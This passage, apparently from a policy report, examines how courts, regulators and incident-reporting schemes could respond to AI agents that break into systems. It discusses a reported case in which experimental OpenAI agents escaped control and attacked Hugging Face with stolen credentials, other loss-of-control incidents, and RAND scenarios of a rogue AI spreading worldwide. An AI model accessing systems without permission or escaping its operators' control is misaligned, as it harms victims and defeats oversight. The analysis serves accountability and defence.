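A website that excludes agents can also make mistakes, such as blocking people whose browsing resembles an agent's. Its reasons for excluding agents may also be partly commercial. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and the judges found that it had only weak evidence that Comet threatened its security or its customers' goodwill.

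### A warrant or an injunction

Police may have trouble getting a search warrant if an agent broke into a server in a way that nobody intended. They don't have to name a suspect, but they must show probable cause to believe that somebody committed a crime, and an unintended break-in may not be a crime. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also makes it hard to treat the agent as the culprit, because the court held that a tool can't be the one who accesses a computer.

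The botnet provision in Rule 41 has the same limit. It would be more useful against an agent that had taken over strangers' computers in five or more districts after a criminal released it or its operator broke the law through recklessness. Removing the agent from those computers would be much like removing malware, but stopping it on the operator's own machines would need some other legal authority.

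A civil court can order somebody to stop doing harm without deciding that anyone committed a crime. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is seeking such an order against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a type of claim that governments also bring against polluters, and that people who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Besides the order, it wants the profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

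OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Some facts are also in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but in OpenAI's technical report, an alert about its own systems came first.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the case without merit. The non-profit relies on a California law, in force since January, which stops companies that developed or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the rest of the non-profit's argument, that the state's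 hacking law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. So even if OpenAI can't blame its agents, the non-profit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

An injunction must be addressed to somebody, but it doesn't have to name the operator. In the Coreflood case, the government sued 13 people it couldn't identify. A court could likewise order a hosting company to disconnect an unknown person's agent.

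A bigger problem is that courts can be too slow. Amazon waited about four months for its temporary ban, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. Courts can act much faster if they hear only one side, but that is how Microsoft got control of No-IP's domains and cut off No-IP's customers. An injunction is better suited to making a company change how it tests agents than to stopping an agent that is already loose.

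### Regulators

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can investigate a company, fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales, and restrict a model's access to the European market. Restricting access could keep a dangerous model from customers, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents in July, because they were running on experimental models inside OpenAI.

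In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins, including whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On December 6, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

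The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the agents got out. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption did apply, the Commission would have the least power over some of the most dangerous agents, because companies test agents without safeguards they would keep in a product.

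American regulators have no general power of this kind. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), but Congress has not passed one. States have mostly asked questions, and 15 of them were demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

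The federal government can sometimes get a model withdrawn without such a law, as its order to Anthropic in June showed. An official with a kill switch might cut off every user, because stopping a whole model is simpler than finding the one account used to do harm. Any bill would need to specify how narrow an order must be and how quickly a company can challenge it.

### Would identifiers and reports have saved time?

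Chan and colleagues also propose identifiers for agents and systems for reporting incidents. A website's operator could use an identifier to find out who is responsible for an agent. The label missing from Comet is a very basic identifier. Another option is a contact point at each AI company, where a victim could ask whether an agent belongs to the company or one of its customers. The delays of 2026 are a rough test of all three ideas.

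| Delay in 2026 | Identifier | Contact point | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face took about a week to learn whose agents had attacked it | Unlikely to help, because the agents were using stolen credentials | Could have saved several days | Could have helped if OpenAI had reported the signs it saw in May and June |
| Scott Shambaugh waited about a week for the agent's operator to come forward | Would help if the sites hosting its accounts had required one | Might have helped a little, but the operator used several companies' models | No |
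| Parse learned of an attempt to use its product after about three months | Only if Parse had noticed the attempt | No, because Parse had no reason to ask | Yes, once OpenAI had discovered the attempt |
| OpenAI let its test continue after the alert on June 27 | No | No | Perhaps, if someone outside had questioned the decision |
| OpenAI took over five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests on July 19 | No | No | No |

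*These are judgements about what might have happened, not findings from the investigations.*

The contact point looks most useful for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had records of its agents' commands, so it could have searched them for Hugging Face's name on July 13. If it had found a match that day, it could have stopped the agents before they attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19. But the two companies were in touch by July 17 and still didn't make the connection, so a contact address would not have been enough without a duty for OpenAI to search its records and answer within, say, a day.

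Identifiers work best for agents that are behaving well. An operator who wants to avoid being blocked has a reason to leave the identifier off, as the dispute over Comet suggests. An agent that steals passwords might steal an identifier too, which could lead a victim to pursue the wrong operator. A website could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would first have to tell them apart from people.

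Reporting duties would do more for victims who don't know they are victims. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website, but the public didn't hear about it until September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says the Commission had received an incident report from the company. A report in May would have given regulators more than a month to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and at that point OpenAI's heads of incident response didn't understand what its agents were doing.

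### If an agent were everywhere

All these measures depend on finding a company that can act. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The paper, published by the research organisation RAND, is a preliminary look at a few extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet everywhere. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the paper concludes that none of the options is reliable, and that all are highly uncertain and could do enormous damage to everyone else.

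RAND has also run an exercise in which participants acted as the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that one of the main things they needed was to find out who was behind the attack. Governments would have more ways to investigate than Hugging Face did, but they would be choosing among responses that could harm millions of people, possibly before they knew who was responsible.
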